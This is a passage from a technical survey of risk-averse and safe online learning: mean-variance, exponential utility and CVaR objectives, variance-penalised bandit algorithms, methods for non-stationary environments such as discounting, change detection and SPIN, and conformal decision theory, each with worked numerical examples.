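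One repair lets the agent discard part of any reward before it computes the score. Černý and colleagues define the value of a random reward W as the highest mean-variance score of W − Y over all amounts Y ≥ 0 that the agent might discard. In the gamble, the best choice is to keep 2.78 of the 10, which gives a score of 0.14, so the agent now accepts. However, it would give the same score to a 10% chance of 1,000, since it would again keep only 2.78. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) makes the general objection that the repaired agent, though it never prefers the worse of two prospects, may be indifferent between the two.

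### Plans that change halfway

Further problems arise when the operator penalises the variance of the total reward over several steps. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes a task in which the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses whether to collect a further reward of 1. Always collecting it gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Collecting it only after an initial 0 gives a total of exactly 1, with zero variance.

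At ρ = 3, the first plan scores 0.75 and the second scores 1, so the agent plans to turn down a free reward if the first step pays 1. But once the first step has paid 1, that payment is no longer uncertain, and an agent that reconsiders will take the second reward. Switching to the plan it originally judged worse is called *time inconsistency*. An agent that never reconsiders avoids this but has to give up the reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that such an agent may seek losses after unexpectedly good results.

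Finding the best plan can also be hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this with a task that half the time ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent goes through n steps, and at step i it must choose to either gain or lose a fixed amount rᵢ. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly. To achieve this, the agent has to divide the n numbers into two groups with equal sums. That problem is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

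The proof relies on large numbers. If rewards are small integers, the agent can include its running total in the description of its situation and solve a linear programme for the possible combinations of E[W] and E[W²], where W is the total reward. With 20 situations, 100 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, this creates a manageable 4,000 or so combined situations. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give an approximation for general rewards. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes a new method for the exact problem and describes the earlier literature as having no efficient approach.

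A system that scores each case separately avoids these difficulties because it only compares two numbers. The difficulties can return if the operator penalises fluctuations over time. Vakili and Zhao show that the best policy may then switch between outputs depending on the rewards so far, even when the system knows every reward distribution. If the system has to learn the variances, it incurs additional regret (see the next section). For arbitrary reward sequences, no learner can guarantee that this regret grows more slowly than time (see the section on adversaries).

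### Exponential utility

*Exponential utility* replaces the score with

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)],

where R is the total reward and a negative β makes the agent averse to risk. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show that for small β this is approximately E[R] + (β/2) · Var(R). Setting β = −2ρ therefore gives nearly the same choices as the mean-variance objective when risks are small.

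The two objectives differ when risks are large. At β = −0.4, which corresponds to ρ = 0.2, the 10% chance of 10 is worth about 0.26, so the agent accepts the gamble. A larger prize always adds value, but very little. Even a 10% chance of a million is worth less than 0.27.

Exponential utility also removes the time inconsistency. Adding a certain reward of 1 raises the value by exactly 1, so the agent in the two-step task always collects the second reward. More generally, the agent can plan backwards from the last step, using

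value of an action = immediate reward + (1/β) · ln E[exp(β · value of the next situation)].

Penalising variance can increase regret when the agent has to learn how the environment works. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of time, worst-case regret must grow exponentially with |β| and the number of steps per episode H. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, their own upper bounds on regret contain the factor (e^(3u) − 1)/u, where u = |β|H². At β = −0.4, this factor is about twice its risk-neutral value for one-step episodes and about 4,500 times that value for three-step episodes. Actual regret may be far lower than these bounds.

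Exponential utility accounts for thin evidence only if the operator applies it to the unknown success rate or to a total over many cases. For a single yes-or-no outcome, it depends only on the expected success rate, so B's two successes still beat A's 600 in 1,000 at every β.

### Conditional value-at-risk

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. Christianson, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms*, give several equivalent definitions for losses. For a reward R and a worst share τ, one of them becomes

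CVaR = max over t of (t − E[max(t − R, 0)] / τ).

CVaR is also the lowest expected reward that an opponent could produce by changing the outcome probabilities without raising any of them above 1/τ times its original value. A quantilizer limits its own action probabilities by a ratio of the same form.

CVaR never ranks an output below one that never does better, but it can rate the two equally. In the gamble, the worst half of outcomes are all 0, so at τ = 50% the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a certain 0. Likewise, with yes-or-no outcomes and τ = 10%, every output that fails at least 10% of the time has a CVaR of 0, so A and B tie.

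CVaR becomes useful for a fallback rule when the operator applies it to the uncertain success rate. The average of the worst 10% of plausible rates is 0.35 for B, given its two successes, and 0.57 for A, given its record, so the system keeps A. It would keep A for any tail fraction τ below about 48%. Unlike ρ, τ does not depend on the units of the reward.

Over several steps, CVaR is time-inconsistent too. Suppose τ = 50% and a coin toss pays 10 on heads. On tails, the agent chooses between a certain 4 and a second toss that pays 3 or 6. Before the first toss, the worst half of the outcomes is everything that follows tails, so the agent compares averages of 4 and 4.5 and plans to take the second toss. After tails, the worst half of the second toss is 3, so the agent prefers the certain 4.

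Researchers have tried to plan for CVaR one step at a time by tracking how much of the worst share of outcomes each branch uses up. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that a well-known 2015 method of this kind can choose badly. In the paper's example, the method estimates a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces such failures to inconsistent constraints on the opponent's reweighting for the policy the method returns. An operator who relied on the estimate would leave the default for an output that gives no protection in the worst cases.

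An operator who estimates CVaR directly from outcomes also uses little of the data. With 60 reports and τ = 5%, the estimate is the average of the three worst outcomes.

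## Learning under a variance penalty

A system that penalises variance usually has to estimate it from the same few reports it uses to estimate the mean. It also has to try several outputs to collect those reports, and switching between outputs adds further variance.

Suppose each outcome is a quality score between 0 and 1. The default, A, has a mean of 0.60 and a variance of 0.01. B has a mean of 0.65 and a variance of 0.04. At ρ = 5, A's penalized mean is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and B's is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45, so a system that knew these numbers would keep A.

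### MV-LCB step by step

Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, adapt UCB to this objective. Their algorithm, MV-LCB (for "mean-variance lower confidence bound"), ranks outputs by v − m/ρ. This is the usual mean-variance score divided by −ρ, so the lowest value is best. Each round has four steps:

1. For each output, compute the observed mean and variance from its s reports so far, and combine them as v − m/ρ.
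2. Subtract a margin of (5 + 1/ρ) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2s)).
3. Use the output with the lowest result.
4. Observe the reward and update that output's mean and variance.

(Other papers weight the two terms differently. *Multiarmed Bandits Problem Under the Mean-Variance Setting* (2022), which uses MV-LCB as its benchmark, multiplies the mean by ρ and the variance by 1 − ρ, so a risk weight of 5 here is one sixth there.)

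In the margin, the 5 allows for error in the variance and the 1/ρ for error in the mean. The bound on a variance is therefore five times as wide as the bound on a mean, so it needs 25 times as many reports to reach the same width. At δ = 5%, a width of 0.1 requires 150 reports for the mean and about 3,750 for the variance.

If one output is strictly best, Sani and colleagues show that MV-LCB probably uses each of the others at most 2(5 + 1/ρ)² · ln(1/δ)/Δ² + 1 times, where Δ is the gap in v − m/ρ. They set δ to 1/n² for a horizon of n rounds, so this limit grows only logarithmically with n. But it can be very large. In the quality-score example, where Δ is 0.02, the limit for 10,000 rounds is about 2.5 million uses of B. Even if every observed mean and variance equalled its true value, MV-LCB would use B in about 4,550 of those rounds.

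### How switching adds variance

Suppose a system uses one output a fraction q of the time and another the rest of the time, and their means differ by g. The variance of its rewards is the average variance of the two outputs plus

q(1 − q) · g².

With q = 0.5 and g = 0.2, the extra term is 0.01, even if each output earns the same reward every time. At ρ = 5, this adds 0.05 per case to the penalty, as much as perfect use of context could gain in the 20-context example. *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning* (Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao, 2019) calls this spread *decision variance*.

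MV-LCB does not account for the variance added by switching between outputs with different means. Sani and colleagues give the example of two outputs with constant rewards that differ by g, and a learner whose only objective is low variance. Both outputs have zero variance, so MV-LCB uses them equally often, and the rewards have a variance of g²/4 however long the learner runs. The same can happen whenever two outputs have equal scores but different means.

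A fallback rule that often switches between A and B has the same problem, though the added variance is small if the means are close. In the quality-score example, an even split adds only 0.0006. The added variance depends on how often the system uses each output, so a minimum dwell time does not reduce it by itself. Using A for 5,000 rounds and then B for 5,000 produces the same variance as alternating between them.

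The penalty also applies to variance that comes from useful adaptation to context. Suppose the default always earns 0.60, and a context-specific policy raises this to 0.80 in half of all cases and leaves the rest unchanged. The policy has a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.01, so the system would reject it for any ρ above 10, even though it never earns less than the default. Measuring variance separately within each context avoids this problem.

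### Exploring first and then committing

The second algorithm from Sani and colleagues, ExpExp, limits switching by exploring only at the start. It uses all K outputs equally often for a set number of rounds, then picks the one with the lowest observed v − m/ρ and uses it until the end.

They state that with an exploration phase of K(n/14)^(2/3) rounds, the average regret per round is at most 2K/n^(1/3) for any reward distributions. The proof in the appendix instead gives a longer phase, K(n/4)^(2/3), and a bound of 3K/n^(1/3). For two outputs and 10,000 rounds, the first phase length allows 80 uses of each output and the second allows 184.

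The bounds favour MV-LCB when the outputs are easy to tell apart and ExpExp when they are nearly tied. Sani and colleagues tested this in simulations of up to 250,000 rounds, using the problem on which each algorithm did worst at each horizon. As the horizon grew, MV-LCB's worst average regret levelled off, while ExpExp's kept falling. In a test with 15 outputs, MV-LCB did better when most gaps were large.

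A gap that looks clear can still be too small for MV-LCB to work well. In the quality-score example, if the scores are roughly normally distributed, ExpExp commits to A in about 99% of runs after 80 reports on each output. In those runs it never uses B again, whereas MV-LCB uses B thousands of times.

However, ExpExp has no condition for switching back, so a wrong choice is permanent. It also needs a report from every exploratory use. If only one use in ten produced a report, collecting 80 reports on each output would take 1,600 rounds. At Cider Chat's rating rate, it would take about 27,000 rounds, which is longer than the whole horizon.

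### Which variance the regret bounds count

Published regret bounds for this problem differ partly because their definitions of variance differ. Variance can mean the spread of rewards within a single run, of each round's reward across all possible runs, or of the total reward across those runs. Sani and colleagues compare two policies for choosing between an output that always earns 0 and one that always earns 1. The table adds a third policy and gives the numbers for 100 rounds.

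| Policy | Variance within a run | Variance of each round's reward | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate on a fixed schedule | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once and keep that output | 0 | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| Toss a coin every round | about 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |

Which variance to penalize depends on the application. For a patient who receives a single treatment, it is the variance of that round. For someone saving for retirement, it is the variance of the total, and for an investor who dislikes volatility along the way, it is the variance within a run.

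Vakili and Zhao use the variance within a run and add up regret over all T rounds. For a fixed problem with a clear best output, they prove that regret grows logarithmically, as it does without a variance penalty. Sani and colleagues had shown only a √T rate for MV-LCB's total regret in this case. In the worst case, regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) for any algorithm, compared with √T without the penalty. ExpExp's average regret of T^(−1/3) per round adds up to the same T^(2/3), so its worst-case rate is the best possible.

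The higher rate comes from decision variance. If two outputs' scores differ by Δ, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials. In the ordinary problem, each trial of the worse output loses only Δ. With a variance penalty, each trial also adds about g² of variance, which does not shrink as Δ does. Exploring therefore leads to a loss of about g²/Δ², while committing to an output without exploring may lose ΔT. With g held constant, the two losses are of the same order when Δ is about T^(−1/3), and both are then about T^(2/3).

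In their paper on decision variance, Vakili and colleagues instead compute the mean-variance of each round's reward across possible runs, then sum over rounds. If the system uses the worse of two outputs with probability p in a given round, that round adds p(1 − p)g² to regret, beyond the ordinary loss from using the worse output. For a fixed problem, regret is again logarithmic in T. But they prove that every policy has regret of at least T/(4e) in some environment, even with *full feedback*, where the system sees what every output would have earned. Over a million rounds, that is about 92,000, compared with 10,000 for regret that grows as T^(2/3) and 1,000 for regret that grows as √T, ignoring constants.

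A learner that always picks the output with the better record can have linear regret. If two outputs are nearly tied, chance decides which one has the better record, even with full feedback, so the probability p of picking a given one stays near one half and every round adds about g²/4 to the regret.

The published proof does not establish the result for every policy, though. It uses two nearly identical environments with different best outputs, and reverses some of the policy's choices so that the policy is wrong with probability at most 1/2 in each round. But the reversals needed in one environment may be wrong in the other. A policy that always uses the same output has no decision variance, and on these two environments its regret grows only like √T.

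Some learning policies also appear to avoid linear regret, so it may be a weakness of common algorithms. For example, a learner could vary, on a fixed schedule, how large a lead it requires before choosing one output over the other. In a near tie, most of its choices would then be predictable. With bounded rewards and full feedback, spreading these thresholds over a range of about T^(−1/4) keeps worst-case regret to the order of T^(3/4).

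One algorithm that Vakili and colleagues tested already follows a partly fixed schedule. It uses each remaining output a set number of times, drops any that are clearly worse, and repeats. In simulations with four outputs and 10,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs, it had lower regret than MV-LCB. If the outputs are exactly tied, it keeps using all of them in a predictable order, which adds almost no variance to any round. If variance is measured within a run instead, the same schedule would add g²/4 per round for two outputs.

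An operator can leave decision variance out by penalising only each output's own variance. Regret is then a sum of separate losses, as in the ordinary problem. Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee (2014), in *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, study this approach for general functions of the mean and variance, and find some for which no natural algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than time. All these results assume stable random rewards. (Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman's impossibility results for arbitrary sequences come up in the section on adversaries.)

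### Thompson sampling for the Sharpe ratio

Shah, Khurshid and Ghatak (2025), in *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling*, divide by the variance instead of subtracting it. They score an output by

m / (L + ρv),

where L is a small constant that prevents division by a number near zero. They call this a Sharpe ratio, although the usual Sharpe ratio divides by the standard deviation.

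The same risk weight has a different effect under the ratio than under the subtracted penalty. With L = 0.005 in the quality-score example, the system prefers A under the ratio for any ρ above about 0.014, compared with 1.7 under the subtracted penalty. The ratio also rewards variance when the mean is negative, because dividing a negative number by a larger denominator brings it closer to zero.

To explore, Shah and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*, which acts on random draws of plausible values, as FABLE does. Their algorithm, SRTS, uses each output once and then repeats these steps:

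1. For each output, draw a plausible precision (1/v) from a gamma distribution based on its reports.
2. Draw a plausible mean from a normal distribution centred on the observed mean, with variance 1/s after s reports.
3. Compute the ratio from these draws and use the output with the highest one.
4. Observe the reward and update that output's distributions.

An output with few reports sometimes gets the highest ratio because its draws vary widely, and the system then tries it. SRTS explores more than necessary when rewards have low variance, because its second step does not use the variance drawn in the first. In the example, after 100 reports on B, the observed mean has a standard error of 0.02, but the draws have a standard deviation of 0.1.

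For normally distributed rewards, Shah and colleagues state that the regret of SRTS grows logarithmically for a fixed problem, and that no consistently good policy can achieve a better rate. Their regret uses the variance within a run, so it includes decision variance. But the proof of the upper bound relies on a lemma that is false in general. The lemma bounds the variance of the number of times the system uses an output over n rounds by n/2, under any policy. Suppose a policy uses one output in the first round, then keeps it for the remaining 99 rounds if the reward is above its median and switches to another output otherwise. The variance is then about 2,450, while the lemma's limit is 50. SRTS may still have logarithmic regret, but showing this requires an argument specific to SRTS.

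In experiments on synthetic problems, Shah and colleagues report that SRTS improved on existing risk-aware algorithms across a range of risk and return settings.

### Estimating a variance from few reports

MV-LCB's margin has to hold for any rewards between 0 and 1, so it exaggerates how many reports a variance estimate usually needs. If rewards are normally distributed and an output has n reports, the squared standard error of its estimated score m − ρv is approximately

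v/n + 2ρ²v²/n.

The first term comes from estimating the mean and the second from estimating the variance. Having to estimate the variance therefore multiplies the number of reports needed by 1 + 2ρ²v, which is 3 for B in the quality-score example.

Suppose A's score of 0.55 is already known and the operator wants enough reports on B to place its score of 0.45 two standard errors below A's. That takes 16 reports if B's variance is known and 48 if it is not. At Cider Chat's rating rate, collecting 48 reports takes 8,000 uses of B in a single context, or 160,000 uses to collect 48 in each of 20 contexts.

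A variance estimate from very few reports is almost useless. After three reports, a 90% interval for the variance of a normal distribution runs from one third of the observed variance to more than 19 times it. The system can reduce this error by pooling reports across contexts. With three reports in each of 20 contexts, the estimate of a common variance has a standard error of about 22%, compared with 100% for a single context. Pooling works only if the spread of rewards is similar in every context.

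A variance penalty also gives no protection against a rare harm that is missing from the reports. Suppose an output scores 0.7 in 98% of cases and −3 in the rest. Its true mean-variance score at ρ = 5 is about −0.72. But there is a 38% chance that none of 48 reports includes a bad case. If none does, the observed variance is zero and the estimated score is 0.70, so the system would choose this output over A.

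Selective reporting can distort the variance even when it leaves the mean unchanged. If 10% of users would give a score of 0, 80% a score of 0.5 and 10% a score of 1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.05. If users with extreme scores are four times as likely to report as other users, the observed mean is still 0.5, but the observed variance is 0.125.

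## When the environment changes

Old reports are useful only while the conditions that produced them persist. Suppose the default succeeded in 600 of its first 1,000 reported cases, and its true success rate then fell from 60% to 40%. If 40 of the next 100 reports are successes, the running average is 640 out of 1,100, or 58%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 61%. The true rate is now 12 standard errors below the average, but the interval is slightly narrower than it was before the fall.

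If 1% of cases return feedback, collecting those 100 reports takes 10,000 cases. Suppose another output, B, succeeds 55% of the time throughout. The default's running average drops below 0.55 only after 334 new reports, or 33,400 cases. By then the system has lost about 5,000 successes by not using B. A longer record gives more reason to trust the default, but it also makes a decline harder to notice. With 10,000 old reports instead of 1,000, the delay would be ten times as long.

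Budgets also go out of date. At a 1% reporting rate, the 1,000 old reports represent 100,000 uses of the default. If the permitted loss is 10% and the default's mean is recorded as 0.60, the budget rule from Wu and colleagues credits 0.06 successes per use, or 6,000 in total. That would cover about 11,000 failures in a row, all affecting users who arrive after the change. The rule also keeps adding 0.06 per use, although the default's mean is now 0.14 below the minimum of 0.54. After about 43,000 more uses, the real surplus would be gone, but the calculated budget would have grown to about 8,600.

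Kazerouni and colleagues treat the default policy's rewards as known from past data, which works only if the data are recent. A per-round constraint, like the one in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, prevents the learner from using surplus reward from before a change to offset losses after it. But that method's lower bounds on reward can still be out of date, because it assumes a fixed relation between actions and rewards.

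A change is easier to handle when it affects only how often each context occurs. The success rates within each context remain valid, and the system can reweight them to match the new frequencies. It can measure those frequencies without any feedback because it observes the context in every case.

### Forgetting old reports

The simplest way to handle changing success rates is to give old reports less weight. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two versions of UCB that do this. *Sliding-window UCB* uses only the most recent rounds. *Discounted UCB* multiplies the weight of every past report by a factor γ after each round, so γ = 0.99 gives a memory of roughly 100 rounds. Both versions widen the confidence margin when an output has fewer recent reports, so the system eventually retries outputs it has not used recently.

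In the opening example, a window over the default's most recent reports would give these results:

| Reports in window | 95% margin while the rate is stable | Cases until the average falls from 0.60 to 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.14 | 2,500 |
| 100 | ±0.10 | 5,000 |
| 400 | ±0.05 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | ±0.03 | 50,000 |
| No window | ±0.03 at the time of the fall | 100,000 |

A short window reacts quickly but is wrong more often than a long one. If the true rate is 60%, the average of 50 reports falls below 50% by chance in about 6% of checks. With 100 reports, this happens in about 2% of checks.

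Garivier and Moulines derive the same trade-off for discounting. They measure regret against the best output at each moment, not against the best single output overall. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, discounted UCB uses a worse output at most

T(1 − γ) + C/(1 − γ)

times in T rounds with C changes. The first term arises because the system has to keep relearning what it has forgotten. The second arises because old reports mislead it for about one memory length after each change. The two terms are equal when the memory, 1/(1 − γ), is √(T/C). For 10,000 rounds and four changes, that is 50 rounds.

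This calculation assumes a report in every round. If only 1% of cases return feedback, 10,000 cases produce 100 reports, and the same formula gives a memory of five reports. Five reports are too few to reliably distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 40%, although the omitted constants could make the best memory several times longer.

The right memory length also depends on how much the environment will change, which the operator rarely knows. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) sets γ from a *variation budget*, an upper limit on the total change in mean rewards over the period. For two outputs, 10,000 rounds and a limit of 0.20, its formula gives a memory of about 1,700 rounds. If the total change can exceed 0.20, that memory may be too long.

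An algorithm that performs very well in a stable environment can perform poorly if it ignores the possibility of change. Garivier and Moulines prove that any policy with logarithmic regret in a stable setting can have regret of order T/log T over T rounds when changes occur. Such a policy very rarely tries outputs that appear inferior, so one of them could become the best between two trials and go undetected. Over 10,000 rounds, T/log T is about 1,100, compared with 100 for √T, which is close to the best rate that any policy can guarantee when rewards may change.

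Forgetting old reports does the most harm when each context needs its own output. In the 20-context example, a context's own output did better than the default once there were six reports per output, or 240 reports in all. At a 1% reporting rate, collecting that many takes 24,000 cases. If success rates change more often than that, the system never has enough current reports to justify separate outputs. It could still estimate the overall success rate from recent reports and the differences between contexts from a longer history, but only if changes affect all contexts in much the same way.

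### Detecting a change

A system can keep all its reports until it has evidence of a change, then discard them and start again, instead of forgetting continuously. M-UCB, the method in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018), splits the latest reports on an output into an older and a newer half. If the totals of the two halves differ by more than a threshold, it restarts UCB.

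Suppose the operator wants to detect a fall from 60% to 40% nine times in ten, and accepts a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks. Each half then needs about 250 reports. If the system always uses the default, it collects 250 new reports in 25,000 cases. Detecting a fall of 10 percentage points takes about four times as many reports. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, each of which discards useful data.

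A system that has fallen back to A can detect that A has worsened, but not that B has improved. M-UCB therefore reserves a fixed share of rounds for trying every output. If 10% of rounds are reserved and split evenly between two outputs, B gets 5% of all rounds. Collecting 250 reports on B takes 5,000 rounds with full feedback and 500,000 rounds with 1% feedback. If B's success rate averages 0.10 below A's throughout those 500,000 rounds, the trials of B lose 2,500 successes and show only that nothing has changed.

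*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) compares two kinds of restart. A *global restart* discards the reports on every output, while a *local restart* discards only those on the output that triggered the alarm. With 20 contexts and two outputs, a local restart would erase one of 40 records and keep the other 39, which is a large advantage if changes are isolated. But if a single event has changed every context, the system has to detect the change separately in each record.

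After a restart, the system also can't detect anything until it has enough observations to raise an alarm, a limit that *Diminishing Exploration* (2024) notes in a proof. With two halves of 250 reports, collecting these observations takes another 50,000 cases for an output in constant use.

*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) divides regret into the losses from slow detection of changes, forced trials, and ordinary learning after each restart. To bound each loss separately, its analysis keeps the reports from forced trials away from the main learner. When feedback is sparse, this would waste reports that may be the only recent evidence about an output.

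### Forecasting before replacing the default

A policy can look better than the default over the past year and still be the wrong choice for next month. Suppose a candidate policy's success rate fell steadily from 75% to 55% over the year while the default's stayed at 60%. The candidate averaged 65%, but it is now worse than the default.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, propose a method called SPIN that compares policies by their forecast performance instead of their average performance. It is designed to ensure, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that a new policy performs at least as well as an existing safe policy in a future episode.

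No method can achieve this if the environment can change arbitrarily, because past data would not help predict the future. Limiting how fast the environment itself changes may not help much either. Chandak and colleagues show that small changes in the effects of each action can add up over a long task. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a change of 0.01 in the probabilities of the next state can change a policy's total reward by up to 3.8 from one episode to the next, when the largest possible total is 20.

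They therefore assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. The trend is a weighted sum of known functions of time, such as waves of different lengths, plus independent noise. A method that assumes a stable environment is the special case in which the trend is a horizontal line. SPIN then works as follows:

1. Split the past episodes into a training set and a test set.
2. Use importance weighting to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode, fit a trend to these estimates and extend it into the future.
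3. On the training set, choose the candidate with the highest lower bound on its forecast performance.
4. On the test set, compute a lower bound on the candidate's forecast and an upper bound on the safe policy's forecast.
5. Adopt the candidate only if its lower bound is higher. Otherwise, keep the safe policy and collect more data.

The fourth step includes the safe policy because that policy's future performance is also uncertain. To compute the bounds, SPIN creates many artificial histories by randomly flipping the signs of the errors around the fitted trend, then measures how much the forecasts vary. This technique, called the *wild bootstrap*, approaches its stated accuracy only as the number of episodes grows.

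Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which users' interests changed with the seasons. The safe policy was close to optimal at the start. The table shows how often each method adopted a policy worse than the safe one, averaged over 1,000 settings of each algorithm. The target was at most 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no change | Forecasts without a safety test |
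|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed no change performed worst when the environment changed slowly. Faster change made rewards fluctuate more, which widened the test's confidence intervals, so it kept the safe policy more often. Slow change left the intervals narrow while the averages went out of date. But in a stable environment, this simpler test improved on the safe policy by more than SPIN did.

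SPIN also kept violations near the target in a simulation of diabetes treatment, even though performance there need not follow the assumed trend. But the method does not protect against sudden jumps. A straight line fitted to the 1,100 reports in the opening example would put the default's current success rate at about 0.53, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.59, when the true rate is 0.40. SPIN also assumes that the system's own actions do not cause the change, so it does not cover cases where users change their habits in response to the system's outputs.

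A straight-line forecast takes about four times as many reports as a simple average to reach the same precision, because with the same number of reports its standard error at the end of the record is about twice as large.

Later methods for safe improvement do not necessarily solve this problem. Prinster and colleagues state that conformal policy control assumes a stationary environment, because changes in the agent's own policy are known in advance but changes in the world are not. In the earlier three-output example, the policy with the calibrated cap of 4 gave B to 72% of users. If B's rate of harm rose to 10% after calibration, that policy would harm nearly 10% of users, about twice the accepted 5%.

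### Adjusting caution after each loss

A system can also do without a model of change and simply become more cautious after each loss. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a single number λ to set how aggressive a system's decisions are. After each round, the system updates it by

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η · (ε − ℓ(t)),

where ℓ(t) is the loss in that round, between 0 and 1, ε is the average loss the operator accepts, and η is a step size. Losses make the system more conservative, and safe outcomes gradually make it less so.

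Suppose a system uses its context-specific output when that output's predicted risk of failure is below λ, and the default otherwise. With ε = 5% and η = 0.1, each failure lowers λ by 0.095 and each success raises it by 0.005, so it takes 19 successes to offset one failure.

The method limits the average loss for any sequence of cases, even a deliberately chosen one, as long as the decisions are *eventually safe*. This means that there is a level λ_safe and a number of rounds K such that, if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε. If λ starts no more than one step η below λ_safe, the average loss after t rounds, for t of at least K, is at most

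ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The proof adds up the updates to show that the average loss equals ε + (λ(1) − λ(t+1))/(ηt), so it can stay well above ε only if λ keeps falling. But once λ has been below λ_safe for K rounds, losses are low enough to stop λ from falling further. In the example, if the default never fails, λ_safe = 0 and K = 1. Starting from λ = 0.5, the average loss is at most 11% after 100 rounds and 5.6% after 1,000.

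The guarantee holds even when predictions are inaccurate. In a stock-trading simulation, the method kept losses within the chosen limit even when forecasts were slightly worse than no forecast at all, although returns were lower.

The method does need a safe default. A default that fails at random 3% of the time would not strictly meet the condition, because K failures in a row are always possible, but the average loss would probably stay near 5%. A default whose success rate has fallen to 40% is a much bigger problem. The system would keep lowering λ and use only the default, and its average loss would approach 60%. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which applies the method to several agents moving around one another, also has to assume that sufficiently conservative decisions exist.

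Missing feedback breaks the update. Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the system eventually observes the loss from every decision. If 1% of cases return feedback, the system has three simple options:

- It can count silence as success. Then, even if all of 100 cases failed, the one reported failure would lower λ by 0.095 while the other 99 raised it by 0.495. The system would become more aggressive the longer it failed.
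- It can count silence as failure, in which case it soon uses only the default.
- It can update λ only when a report arrives. The guarantee then covers only reported cases, and t counts reports. After 10,000 cases, the limit is 11%, compared with 5.06% under full feedback.

The third option is the most sensible, but if users report failures less often than successes, the average over all cases can be far above the limit.

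A long run of successes can have the same effect as an old budget. After 1,000 safe rounds, λ has risen by 5, and it takes 53 failures in a row to bring it back down. In the example, a predicted risk can't exceed 1, so raising λ above 1 has no immediate effect on decisions but delays the response to later failures. If the operator caps λ at 1, then 11 failures in a row are enough to return the system to the default. The limit on average loss still holds because the cap can only lower λ.

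Even with full feedback, a system can keep its average loss low and still cause a disaster. Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that moved a robot through a crowd recorded on video. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 4.06 m | 0.16 m | Yes | 8.6 s |
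| Conformal, η = 50 | 3.30 m | 0.61 m | Yes | 20.0 s |
| Conformal, η = 100 | 3.79 m | 1.14 m | No | 17.4 s |
| Conformal, η = 1,000 | 3.60 m | 1.27 m | No | 16.2 s |
| Always conservative | 6.29 m | 2.27 m | No | Never arrived |

Every planner met the target, including the two that hit someone. The robot avoided collisions when a larger step size let it react quickly to people nearby, but the bound on average loss does not require it to react that quickly. The results come from one crowded scene, so they don't show which step size would be safe elsewhere.

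### When outcomes arrive very late

A system can't adjust to a loss it hasn't yet observed. If the outcome is whether a customer renews a contract after a year, even a perfect detector will find a change at least a year late. The problem is harder when many decisions depend on the same unknown outcome.

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) study this problem because they want to predict the results of computations too large to run. In their main example, a forecaster predicts a series of fair coin tosses. It predicts the first toss once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and so on, and sees each result only after making all its predictions about that toss.

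The best forecast is always 50%, which has a squared error of 0.25 each time. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has an error of 0 or 1. The latest coin accounts for at least nine tenths of all predictions so far, so if it lands heads, the gambler's average error is at most 0.10 and appears far better than the optimal forecaster's 0.25. If it lands tails, a second gambler who always predicts tails appears better for the same reason.

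No forecaster can make its average regret against both gamblers go to zero, since doing so would require favoring the correct side of every future coin. Regret is therefore a poor way to choose between forecasters here, because it counts thousands of predictions about one coin as if each were separate evidence.

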